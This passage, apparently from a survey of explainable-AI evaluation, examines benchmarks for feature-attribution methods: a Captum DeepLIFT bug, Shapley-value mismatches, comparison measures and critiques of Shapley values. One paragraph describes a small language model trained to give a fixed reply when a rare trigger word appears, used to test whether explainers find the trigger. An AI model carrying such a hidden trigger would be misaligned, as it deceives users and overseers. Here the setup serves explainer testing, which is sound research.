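The uncertainty test exposed a bug in Captum, a widely used library of explainers. The test's network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with softmax. Some features add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities, so their attributions should be zero. The penalty is the average of their squared attributions.

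DeepLIFT had an average penalty of 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 across trials, while every other explainer scored 0.000. The team traced the difference to a normalisation step. DeepLIFT's inventors recommended the step when explaining the logits, but Captum applied it only when explaining the probabilities. Explaining the logits without the step reduced the penalty to 0.991, and adding the step brought it to zero.

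A mask was enough to find this fault, because any credit given to the irrelevant features had to be wrong. The hand-built network mattered more, because a benchmark that used only trained networks would have missed the problem. On the trained network, DeepLIFT's penalty was only 0.002, in line with the other explainers' penalties.

The package's image and text tests don't use hand-built networks, so their scores are harder to interpret. In the image tests, a network classifies a shape on a textured background, and the mask covers the shape. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, 94% to 96% of a convolutional network's attributions fell within the mask. When each shape usually appeared on the same background, the share dropped to between 50% and 53%. The team's explanation is that the network had learned to use the background. If so, a good explainer should produce lower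 scores. A vision transformer reached only 68% to 71% even with balanced backgrounds, and the mask can't show whether the network or the explainers were responsible.

The text test uses a small language model that the team trained to give a fixed reply whenever a certain rare word appears. An explainer's score is the credit it gives that word divided by the total positive credit it gives. On the first version of the model, no explainer scored above 0.08. On a second version, trained to respond more reliably, removing one token at a time scored 1.000 and Shapley sampling scored 0.669. The explainers were the same in both runs, so the low scores on the first model are weak evidence about how good the explainers are.

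### Why correct Shapley values can lose

When two features interact, the effect ablation assigns to each depends on which is removed first. Suppose that x has a weight of 1 when c = 0 and a weight of 3 when c = 1, and that both x and c equal 1, so the output is 3. For interacting features, the benchmark removes x first, which lowers the output from 3 to 0, and then c, which changes nothing more. The reference values are therefore 3 for x and 0 for c.

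The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over both orders of adding the features. Starting from the baseline of (0, 0), x contributes 1 if it is added before c and 3 if it is added after, an average of 2. The category c contributes 0 if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, an average of 1. The benchmark counts each of the resulting Shapley values, (2, 1), as wrong by 1, even though they are calculated correctly and have the right total.

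For conflicting features, the benchmark uses the opposite order. Let x = 1 with a weight of 1, and let c = 1 cancel it, so that the output is 0. Removing c first raises the output from 0 to 1, which gives c a score of −1. Removing x then lowers the output to 0, which gives x a score of 1. The reference for (x, c) is therefore (1, −1). In the Shapley calculation, x contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if c is already present, while c contributes −1 if x is already present and 0 otherwise. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of (0.5, −0.5).

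The table gives the attributions for both pairs under both orders.

| Pair | x removed first | c removed first | Shapley values | Benchmark's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Conflicting | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) |

Shapley values lie halfway between the attributions that the two removal orders produce, so their error is the same whichever order the benchmark uses. The error of the gradient-based methods depends heavily on the order. On the hand-built conflict network, these methods return (0, 0) because the cancellation reduces the gradients in the hidden layer to zero. If the benchmark removed x first here, as it does for interacting features, (0, 0) would be exactly right. If it removed c first for interacting features, the gradient-based answer of (3, 0) would be wrong by 2 on each feature, twice the error of the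 Shapley values.

There is a case for (1, −1). In the paper's example, a model predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Scores of (0, 0) would hide both influences. For this reason, *Hidden conflicts in neural networks and their implications for explainability* (2025), by an overlapping team, proposes an explainer that reports positive and negative influences separately. However, this argument concerns what an explanation should reveal, and it doesn't follow from the network's formula.

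Integrated Gradients may also be correct by its own definition when it returns (0, 0). Along its path, c passes through fractions such as 0.5 that never occur in the data, and the network's designer is free to choose how the network handles them. For the interacting pair, the smooth formula x·(1 + 2c) gives the right output at c = 0 and c = 1, and Integrated Gradients would return (2, 1) for it, the same as the Shapley values. Its zero error on the benchmark means the hand-built network must follow some other curve between c = 0 and c = 1.

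The results from the trained networks support this interpretation. On interacting features, the error of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.000 on the hand-built networks to 0.084 on the trained ones. The error of Shapley sampling barely changed, from 0.073 to 0.074, and became the lowest of any method. With a baseline of zero, Shapley sampling queries the network only at c = 0 and c = 1, where the trained and hand-built networks largely agree.

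### Mismatch and sampling error

Shapley sampling's reported scores also include sampling error, in addition to the error from the mismatch in targets. The conflict test allows a rough separation of the two. An explainer that returns (0, 0) is wrong by 1 on each feature of the pair, while exact Shapley values are wrong by 0.5, so their squared error is a quarter as large. The gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175, so exact Shapley values would have scored about 0.044 on the same data. The remaining 0.011 of Shapley sampling's 0.055 would come from sampling.

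The interaction test has no such benchmark, but one can be estimated from the package's default settings. According to the documentation of XAI-Units' *datagenerator*, weights lie between −1 and 1, the continuous features have a standard deviation of 1, and c is zero half the time. When c = 1, each Shapley value differs from the reference by half the difference between the two weights, times x. If the weights are uniformly distributed, the squared difference between them averages 2/3, so the squared mismatch averages 1/6. The mismatch is zero when c = 0, so the overall average is half that, 1/12 or about 0.083.

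The reported error of 0.073 is slightly lower, with a standard deviation of 0.067 across the five trials. If the experiment used the defaults and every feature belonged to an interacting pair, the mismatch alone could explain the whole error. The same assumptions predict 1/24, or 0.042, for the conflict test, close to the 0.044 obtained above.

Drawing more orders would bring Shapley sampling's error closer to that of the exact Shapley values, not to zero. Sampling error can even improve the score. If x comes first in a share p of the sampled orders, the estimate for the conflicting pair is (p, −p), and each feature's squared error is (1 − p)². An unbalanced sample with p = 0.6 would have an error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the exact Shapley values. A small demonstration in XAI-Units' *Quickstart* may show this effect. DeepLIFT had an error of 0.142 on conflicting features. Exact Shapley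 values should have a quarter of that error, or 0.036, but Shapley sampling had an error of 0.031.

The Boolean AND test isolates sampling error because its reference attributions equal the Shapley values. Its inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, so zero isn't a valid baseline. Instead, the baseline is all false when the output is true and all true when the output is false. The reference divides the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from the baseline. Those inputs are interchangeable and the rest are dummies, so the symmetry, efficiency and dummy requirements give the same division. Shapley sampling's error of 0.010 and KernelSHAP's 0.355 on this test are therefore estimation error. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values on the conflict test, so most of its 0.470 there must be estimation error too.

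A similar mismatch can arise when researchers measure the reference on a finished network instead of designing one. *FlyHack* (2026) examines a model of a visual system and scores its internal connections rather than its inputs. The reference is the effect of replacing each of 604 connections, one at a time. The study used the replacement values as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, but the method still moves all the connections together along its path. Across ten models and two behaviours, Integrated Gradients left 127 of the 400 connections with the largest measured effects out of its top 40. EAP, a simpler gradient approximation, missed 72.

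### Correcting the reference for each explainer

Additive models let evaluators adjust for some of these differences in aim. An additive model is a sum of functions that each use one or a few features, and the value of each function is an exact contribution that evaluators can read directly from the model. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME and SHAP scores with references taken from logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log odds are sums of this kind.

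Neither SHAP nor LIME is designed to return such contributions directly. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, therefore convert the scores before comparing them. Suppose one part of a model is 2x, where x has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For an input with x = 3, that part contributes 6. SHAP measures from the average and returns 2 × (3 − 2) = 2, so the conversion adds back the average contribution of 4. LIME standardises the feature and finds a slope of 1 per standard deviation. The conversion divides this by 0.5 to get a slope of 2 per unit, then multiplies by x to get 6.

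When the model has a function of two features but the explainer scores them separately, the MatchEffects algorithm adds up the explainer's scores for the pair and compares only the sum. It therefore treats scores of (3, 0) and (2, 1) as equivalent, since both add up to 3.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, then on additive models trained on real data. In the second experiment, they read the contributions from the trained functions themselves, so it didn't matter whether the models had learned the true rule behind the data. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. SHAP's average distance was at most 0.003 for the six tabular models and 0.049 for a network that classified digits. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the generated formulas, every explainer became less accurate as the interactions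 grew in number and size. (LIME seemed to improve with more features, but only because it failed to run on many of the harder formulas.)

The conversion removes differences in units and starting points, so an explainer is no longer penalized for reporting a slope per standard deviation or measuring from the average. Explainers can still differ in what they measure, though. For the function x² at x = 3, the contribution is 9, while the slope is 6, and multiplying the slope by x gives 18. A LIME-style explainer that found the local slope exactly would be wrong by a factor of two, because slope times value equals the contribution only for a straight line through zero.

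The conversion also assumes marginal Shapley values. In the earlier example where the model returns x1 and x2 is a copy, the contributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0) and their averages are (0.5, 0). Adding these averages to the marginal Shapley values of (0.5, 0) gives the correct (1, 0), but adding them to the conditional values of (0.25, 0.25) gives (0.75, 0.25). Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, which estimates conditional values, did worse than SHAP. On the housing data, SHAPR had distances of 0.111 and 0.209, while SHAP had 0.001. A mismatch in value functions could explain at least part of that gap. In XAI-Bench, whose references are conditional, SHAPR did better than SHAP.

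Adding back the averages can inflate SHAP's scores, because the averages come from the reference. For the model 2·x1 + 3·x2, where both features average 10, the contributions at the input (11, 9) are (22, 27). An explainer that returned zero for both features would have (20, 30) after the conversion, a cosine distance of only 0.005 from the reference. Subtracting the averages from the reference instead would avoid this, because the target would be (2, −3) and the zeros would capture none of it.

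MatchEffects checks only the sum of the scores within an interaction, so it does not test how credit is divided among the features. The Saabas scores for cough and fever would pass, as would any other pair that adds up to 60, such as 1,000 and −940. Overlapping interactions weaken the test further. If a model is the sum of x1·x2, x2·x3 and x3·x4, the overlaps link all four features into one group, so the test checks only their total.

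In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) impose an additive structure on models that lack one. Their method, AddCBR, takes a fixed weight for each feature from a trained XGBoost model, multiplies it by the feature's value, and rescales the products to sum to the prediction. They checked it by deleting features and observing how the predictions changed. But fixed weights can't describe an interaction. With weights of 2 and 1, AddCBR would give the interacting pair (2, 1) when x = 1, matching the Shapley values. When x = 2 and the output is 6, it would give (4.8, 1.2), while the Shapley values are (4, 2) and removing x first gives (6, 0). Comparing an explainer with AddCBR therefore measures how much two explainers disagree.

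## Which errors each kind of comparison catches

Every test of an explainer needs an expected answer and a way to compare the explainer's output with it, and the two can be chosen separately. The expected answer can be a full set of values or only a pattern. The comparison can measure distance, correlation or rank agreement, or return only a pass or fail. Muschalik and colleagues, for example, scored estimators against the same exact Shapley values with both mean squared error and Precision@5. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a pattern, efficiency, but reported how far the total was off.

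If an evaluator computes exact Shapley values and then checks only the order of the features, the result is in effect a pattern-based test.

### Five measures and four faulty outputs

Let φᵢ be the reference value of feature i, aᵢ the explainer's score for it, and d the number of features. A bar denotes an average over the features. Five common measures are:

- Mean squared error: (1/d) Σ (aᵢ − φᵢ)²
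- Pearson correlation: Σ (aᵢ − ā)(φᵢ − φ̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)² ]
- Spearman correlation: 1 − 6 Σ Dᵢ² / [d(d² − 1)], where Dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two lists. If there are ties, one calculates the Pearson correlation of the ranks instead.
- Top-k precision: the number of features in the top k of both lists, divided by k
- Pairwise rank agreement: the number of pairs of features that both lists put in the same order, divided by the number of pairs, d(d − 1)/2

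The table shows the result of each comparison for the reference values (4, 2, 1, 0) and four faulty outputs. The last three columns test the assertions that the features rank in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, that feature 4 gets zero, and that the scores add up to 7.

| Output | Mean squared error | Pearson | Spearman | Top-2 precision | Pairwise agreement | Ranking | Dummy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
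| Scaled by ten: (40, 20, 10, 0) | 425.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Shifted by one: (5, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Flattened: (1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6) | 1.88 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sign reversed: (−4, −2, −1, 0) | 21 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The three rank-based measures give a perfect score to every output except the one with reversed signs, and they catch that one only because the table ranks features by value, which puts −4 last. Krishna and colleagues choose the top features by magnitude instead. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives an example with scores of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, in which the feature with −0.9 ranks first. Under that convention, the sign-reversed output would pass the ranking assertion and get 1 on all three rank-based measures, even though it has the direction of every effect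 wrong. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 19 considered the direction of a contribution critical, so a test that ranks by magnitude needs a separate check of the signs.

Mean squared error detects all four faults, but its size is a poor guide to what kind of fault occurred. The shifted output has the smallest error, but it still credits a feature that has no effect. The flattened output's error is only slightly lower than the 2.19 that results from giving every feature 1.75. The scaled output has by far the largest error, but dividing its values by ten would correct it completely.

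Pearson correlation, which GT-Shapley uses, does not change with the scaling or the shift and barely changes with the flattening. One large feature can also dominate it. If the reference is (100, 3, 2, 1) and the output is (100, 1, 2, 3), the Pearson correlation is 0.999, even though the last three features are in the opposite order. The Spearman correlation is only 0.2.

With two features, the Pearson correlation is always 1 or −1 when it is defined, because a straight line passes through any two points. For the model where a cough adds 10 points, the Shapley values are 35 and 30, but an output of (1,000, −940) would still get a perfect correlation of 1. For the original cough-and-fever model, where the reference is (30, 30), the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

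### Regions and points

We can treat an attribution as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. An exact reference is a single point, and a pattern is a region of acceptable answers. With two features, equal scores form a diagonal line, and the pattern "cough above fever" covers everything on one side of it.

For each measure, the table lists the outputs that get a perfect score when the reference is (4, 2, 1, 0). Carmichael and Scheirer used cosine distance.

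| Measure | Outputs with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Only (4, 2, 1, 0) |
| Cosine distance | Any positive multiple of (4, 2, 1, 0) |
| Pearson correlation | Any positive multiple, plus any constant |
| Spearman correlation, pairwise agreement | Any scores in the right order |
| Top-2 precision | Any scores that put features 1 and 2 above features 3 and 4 |

Each row's region contains the one above it, so an evaluator who moves down the table can detect fewer errors but can compare explainers that use different units. With only two features, the Pearson region contains every output in the right order, so Pearson correlation can't detect any error that a ranking would miss.

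A tiny error can also move an output across the edge of a region. Suppose the reference is (1.01, 1.00) and the explainer returns (1.00, 1.01). The mean squared error is 0.0001, but the ranking is wrong and both correlations are −1. Conversely, an output can be far from the reference and still well inside the region. Scores of (0, 0) pass the symmetry test for cough and fever, and so do scores of a million each.

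### Ties, noise and tolerances

Near ties make a ranking test unreliable for any explainer that uses sampling. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true values of two features differ by 1, the explainer will almost never rank them in the wrong order. If they differ by 0.01, it will do so in about 47% of runs. The expected squared error of each score is 0.01 in both cases.

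*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose what to keep in a language model's context, bases its sample requirement for a correct top-K ranking on the gap between the K-th value and the next one. In its bound, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so resolving a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many samples as resolving a gap of 1. A test designer can avoid this problem by building a model with a wide gap, as in Compare-xAI's "A and (B or C)" test.

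When the model isn't under the designer's control, the scoring can allow for ties. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, count a set of k features as correct if no other set of that size has a larger total Shapley value. If two features tie for the last place, either can be included. For near ties they use the inclusion–exclusion error, the smallest tolerance ε at which every chosen feature's value is at most ε below the lowest value in the true top k, and every omitted feature's value is at most ε above it. In the example with 1.01 and 1.00, choosing the feature with value 1.00 as the top one gives an error of only 0.01.

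Tolerances on the scores themselves must suit the size of the attributions. In the data-valuation setting of Tamine and colleagues, the Shapley values approach zero as data owners are added, so an estimator that returned zero for every owner would eventually satisfy any fixed tolerance. Dividing the mean squared error by the mean squared reference value prevents this, because an all-zero output then always scores 1. On this scale, the flattened output above scores 0.36 and the sign-reversed one scores 4.

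### When the measures pick different winners

These differences can change which method performs better. In *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering*, Deutch, Frost and colleagues (2021) calculated Shapley values for database entries instead of model features. In their example, the entries are flights, and the query checks whether one can get from the United States to France with at most one connection. A flight's Shapley value measures how much it contributes to the answer "yes".

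Deutch and colleagues' fast method, CNF Proxy, rewrites the query as a list of conditions that must all hold. It then calculates Shapley values for the average of the conditions instead of their product, which is much easier. The values are usually wrong, but Deutch and colleagues expected their order to be roughly right.

CNF Proxy was compared with KernelSHAP wherever exact Shapley values could be computed. With 50 samples per database entry, KernelSHAP had an average squared error of 0.002, against 0.014 for CNF Proxy. However, CNF Proxy found an average of 98.9% of the true top five entries, while KernelSHAP found 96.1%. CNF Proxy also took less than a hundredth of the time. It was therefore the better method for someone who wants to know which entries matter most.

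CNF Proxy's ranking is not guaranteed to be correct, though. In the flight example, CNF Proxy gives zero to the only direct flight, which has the highest Shapley value, about 0.41.

Kolpaczki and colleagues explain part of why accuracy and ranking can come apart. Squared error depends on how much each estimate varies, but the order of two features depends on how much the difference between their estimates varies. For features i and j, the variance of that difference is

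σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2 Cov(i, j)

where σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the variances of the two estimates and Cov(i, j) is their covariance. If both estimates tend to be too high or too low together, the covariance is positive and the shared error cancels. For example, let two true values differ by 0.1 and let each estimate have a standard deviation of 0.1. With independent errors, the explainer reverses the features in about 24% of runs. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, it does so in about 1%. The expected squared error is the same either way.

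Kolpaczki and colleagues use this by evaluating all features on the same sampled coalitions, so that the estimates share more of their error. In their experiments, methods that estimated all the values well weren't necessarily good at finding the top k features, and vice versa.

Rank correlation can also hide a large improvement. In *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each of ten features contributes to a model's accuracy. They had 300 complete records and another 6,000 from three sites, each of which did not record two of the features. They computed the reference values by evaluating all 1,024 coalitions on 50,000 separate records. The table shows results for two of their three formulas, averaged over 100 repetitions. The squared errors are totals over the ten features.

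| Method | Interactions: squared error | Interactions: Spearman | Non-polynomial: squared error | Non-polynomial: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records only | 0.550 | 0.97 | 0.061 | 0.95 |
| Missing values replaced by averages | 0.129 | 0.98 | 0.062 | 0.86 |
| FUSHAP, the proposed method | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.94 |
| All records complete (oracle) | 0.065 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.96 |

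On the formula with interactions, FUSHAP cut the squared error by a factor of more than eight but raised the Spearman correlation by only 0.01. On the non-polynomial formula, using only the complete records gave almost the same squared error as filling in averages, but a clearly better ranking.

Over repeated runs, squared error can also be split into squared bias and variance. On the non-polynomial formula, filling in averages gives a squared error of 0.062, of which 0.060 is squared bias, so rerunning that method and averaging the results would hardly help. Using only the complete records gives a squared bias of 0.036 and a variance of 0.025.

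Even the oracle reached only 0.96 on this formula because some features are tied. Four of the ten features don't appear in the formula, and two pairs of the others are interchangeable. An estimator that broke these ties at random but got everything else right would average about 0.96. The differences between 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 in the last column are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

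Li and colleagues also tried discarding every feature missing from at least one site, which left only the four features the non-polynomial formula doesn't use. They report a squared error of 0.374 for this method but no Spearman correlation, presumably because all the scores were zero and couldn't be ranked.

### Passing by chance

A region can be large enough for a random guess to land in it. The pass rates below are for an explainer that assigns scores at random, with no ties and every order equally likely.

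| Requirement | Chance of passing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One feature ranks above another | 1/2 | 50% |
| A particular feature ranks first | 1/d | 3 features: 1 in 3 |
| The top k are the right features | 1 in d!/[k!(d − k)!] | Top 5 of 7: 1 in 21 |
| All features are in the right order | 1/d! | 4 features: 1 in 24 |

With ten features, the chance of guessing the full order is about 1 in 3.6 million. When two assertions share a feature, multiplying their separate chances gives the wrong result. The chance of passing both "A above B" and "B above C" by guessing is 1 in 6, not 1 in 4, because only one of the six possible orders of A, B and C satisfies both.

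Graded measures also have chance levels, which differ enough to affect how one reads published results. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven COMPAS features. Two random sets of five share at least three features and an average of 5/7 of their members, or 71%. Random rankings would, on average, agree on the order of half of all feature pairs, but they would place the same feature at the same rank for only 1/7 of the top five positions, and their rank correlation would be zero. Krishna and colleagues found slightly higher values for shared top features and pairwise agreement than for their other measures. Those two measures would also be higher by chance, so the pattern doesn't show that explainers agree more about which features matter than about their exact ranks.

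The random baseline in Compare-xAI gives a useful floor for the ranking tests but not for the symmetry test, because random scores would almost never pass an exact test of equality. The symmetry test needs a baseline of constant scores, which are also uninformative.

Repeating a test on more inputs makes a lucky pass less likely only if the guesses are independent. Five independent guesses at which of three features matters most would all be right 1 time in 243. But an explainer with a bug that always favoured the first column would pass every time if the important feature was always in that column. Shuffling the columns between runs exposes such a bug.

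### Scores that stay constant

Rawal and colleagues argue against this kind of evaluation because large regions of explanations can get the same result. Their example is a linear model with two features and coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, which they use as the reference for every input, as is common practice. They apply six measures: shared top features, agreement in rank, agreement in sign, agreement in both, rank correlation, and pairwise agreement. Any explanation with two positive scores, the first larger than the second, gets the same result on all six, so scores of (0.31, 0.30) do as well as scores of (1,000, 1).

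The same holds when the model changes. Models with coefficients of (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01) are very different, but a given explanation gets the same scores for each. Rawal and colleagues call this absurd and use the argument to motivate AXE, their own measure, which needs no reference.

The six measures don't include squared error. The table compares the explanation (0.7, 0.3), which is exactly right for the original model, with the coefficients of all four models.

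| Model's coefficients | The six rank and sign measures | Mean squared error | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | Perfect | 0.084 | 0.077 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | Perfect | 0.273 | 0.070 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | Perfect | 0.273 | 0.002 |

Squared error distinguishes the original model from the other three, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to it. However, all points at the same distance from the explanation get the same error. The last two models are equally far away and so get the same error, although one has coefficients about 50 to 100 times as large as the other's. But only one point has an error of zero, so a wrong explanation can never get a perfect score. Cosine distance falls in between, as it barely distinguishes (0.7, 0.3) from (0.02, 0.01), whose proportions are similar.

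Rawal and colleagues also object that these evaluations favour the same explanation for every input. This problem comes from using fixed coefficients as the reference, so it affects squared error just as much. Using a reference that depends on the input solves it for both kinds of measure. With marginal Shapley values, the reference for a person who is one unit above average on both features is (0.7, 0.3). For someone who is one unit above average on the first feature and three on the second, it is (0.7, 0.9). The correct order of the two features is therefore reversed, and a different explanation would score best on a rank measure.

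Rank and sign measures can't detect differences in the size of attributions, and whether this matters depends on the purpose. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, consider someone choosing among models that make similar predictions, for example with coefficients of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3). That person needs to know how much more one model relies on the first feature, which a ranking doesn't show. But someone checking whether LIME and SHAP both rank the more influential feature first needs a measure that ignores size.

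### Combining assertions

An evaluator can narrow a large set of passing outputs by requiring several patterns at once. Each of the four faulty outputs in the table fails at least one of the three assertions, though no single assertion catches all four.

Scores can pass any two of the three assertions and still have an arbitrarily large error. The scores (1,006, 1, 0, −1,000) satisfy ranking and efficiency, (1,000, −990, −3, 0) satisfy dummy and efficiency, and any positive multiple of the reference satisfies ranking and dummy. To pass all three, the scores of the first three features must be positive, be in descending order and add up to 7, which keeps the mean squared error below 3.5.

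That bound is still loose, because scores of (6.9, 0.09, 0.01, 0) pass every assertion with an error of 3.26, which is larger than the flattened output's 1.88. Another assertion could exclude these scores, such as one requiring feature 1's score to be at most three times feature 2's, but the designer would have to know something about the sizes of the correct values to write it.

CNF Proxy is a real method that can pass several assertions and still be wrong. Deutch and colleagues use the example formula "(A or B) and (A or C or D)". The table shows its Shapley values and CNF Proxy's output, in twelfths.

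| Method | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| CNF Proxy | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

CNF Proxy ranks A first and B second, and gives C and D equal scores. Its scores add up to the correct total, so it passes the ranking, symmetry and efficiency checks even though it gives C and D each twice their Shapley value.

Equalities narrow the region more than rankings do, because each independent equality removes one dimension, while a ranking only cuts away part of the region. With d features, d independent equalities leave a single point, so the patterns become an exact reference. For cough and fever, symmetry and efficiency give (30, 30). Trained models seldom have that many known equalities. If a model has 20 features and no two are interchangeable, the only equalities available may come from efficiency and any dummy features. With three dummies,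 the remaining scores could still vary in 16 dimensions.

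## Whether Shapley values are the right target

An explainer's distance from exact Shapley values measures how accurately it computes them. This distance can't show whether Shapley values explain the model well, because exact Shapley values have zero error against themselves, as any reference would. Saabas scores are a poor reference, but if a benchmark used them for the cough-and-fever tree, the Saabas method would have zero error and the Shapley values would have an error of 10 points on each symptom.

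The case for Shapley values must therefore come from outside the comparison. It usually rests on Shapley's axioms, which leave the choice of v open. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, note that no formal proof connects Shapley values to any specific property of explanations. With Olivier Létoffé, they have argued since 2023 that the scores can mislead people even when calculated exactly. Their argument relies on a logic-based definition of relevance.

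### Relevant and irrelevant features

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if dropping any of its features would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The definition of relevance requires minimal sets because a sufficient set stays sufficient when any other feature is added to it.

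In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three binary features, x1, x2 and x3. The output equals x2 when x1 is 1, and x3 when x1 is 0.

For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The features x1 and x2 form the only minimal set whose values guarantee this output, so x3 is irrelevant. To find the Shapley value of x3, we let the value function v average the output over the unknown features, with all eight inputs equally likely. The features are then independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree.

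| Already known | Weight | v before | v after learning x3 | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| x1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/24 |
| x1 and x2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1/8, so the irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. The other two features get −1/4 and −3/8.

The opposite failure occurs at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. The minimal sufficient sets are now {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so all three features are relevant. The table shows the calculation for x1.

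| Already known | Weight | v before | v after learning x1 | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/24 |
| x3 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/24 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two changes cancel, and x1 gets a score of zero despite being relevant.

An irrelevant feature can even rank first. In a four-feature example from Huang and Marques-Silva, the output is 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. When all four features are 1, the output is 0, and the first three features alone guarantee that, so x4 is irrelevant. Yet x4 gets a Shapley value of about 0.17, while the others get −0.12 each.

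### A pattern that can fail the reference

Huang and Marques-Silva's criticism is a set of pattern-based assertions. Irrelevant features should get a score of zero, relevant features should get a nonzero score, and no irrelevant feature should have a larger absolute score than a relevant one. These assertions don't come from the Shapley formula, so exact Shapley values can fail them, as they can fail some tests in Compare-xAI.

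Huang and Marques-Silva used both types of test. They first compared the SHAP library with exact Shapley values on small models and found that the two ranked the features in the same order for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs. This result measures the quality of SHAP's estimates. They then tested whether the exact values themselves met the relevance conditions, which a comparison with exact Shapley values cannot show.

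The conditions don't determine most of the attribution. An explainer that gave every relevant feature a score of 1 and every irrelevant feature a score of 0 would pass, even though it wouldn't distinguish major influences from minor ones. The assertions also need their own justification, because they test explanations only if an attribution is supposed to track this type of relevance.

### How often the conditions fail

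Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that take four binary features and return 0 or 1. The table shows the share of functions for which each failure occurs on at least one of the 16 possible inputs.

| Failure | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
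| A relevant feature gets zero while an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% |

A function counts toward these percentages if just one of its 16 inputs is bad, so they overstate how often individual predictions fail. The paper reports 105,184 cases of an irrelevant feature outranking a relevant one, about 10% of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input. Most of the functions are also arbitrary lists of zeros and ones that no one would expect a model to learn.

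Decision trees trained on six small public datasets are closer to practice, though they too had only six to ten binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for 31% overall. On the xd6 dataset, irrelevant features made up most of the top three for about a quarter of inputs. No relevant feature got a score of zero in any of the trees.

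The failures have been proven to exist for larger models, but there is no good estimate of how common they are. Huang and Marques-Silva show how to construct functions with three or more features in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. With five features, their construction guarantees roughly 65,000 such functions out of about 4.3 billion. They describe these lower bounds as loose, and the true number is probably far higher, judging by the four-feature count.

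### A regression tree

The failures also occur in regression models. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) use a regression tree with two binary features, x1 and x2. The tree outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1.

For the input (1, 1), the average output is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when x1 is known and 1.25 when x2 is known. Learning x1 first adds 0.25, and learning it second takes away 0.25, so its Shapley value is zero. Learning x2 first adds 0.5, and learning it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

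This example is stronger than the switch because it doesn't depend on accepting the logical definition of relevance. Starting from (1, 1), changing x1 alone moves the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x2 alone leaves it unchanged. Yet the Shapley values assign all the credit to x2.

In a regression model, relevance also depends on how large a change counts as a different prediction. Létoffé and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and treat a difference of exactly 0.5 as no change. Under that rule, fixing x2 at 1 would also be sufficient, because the output could only be 1 or 1.5. That would make x2 relevant, contrary to the result they report. Any smaller threshold gives their result. The zero for x1 is a failure whichever threshold is used.

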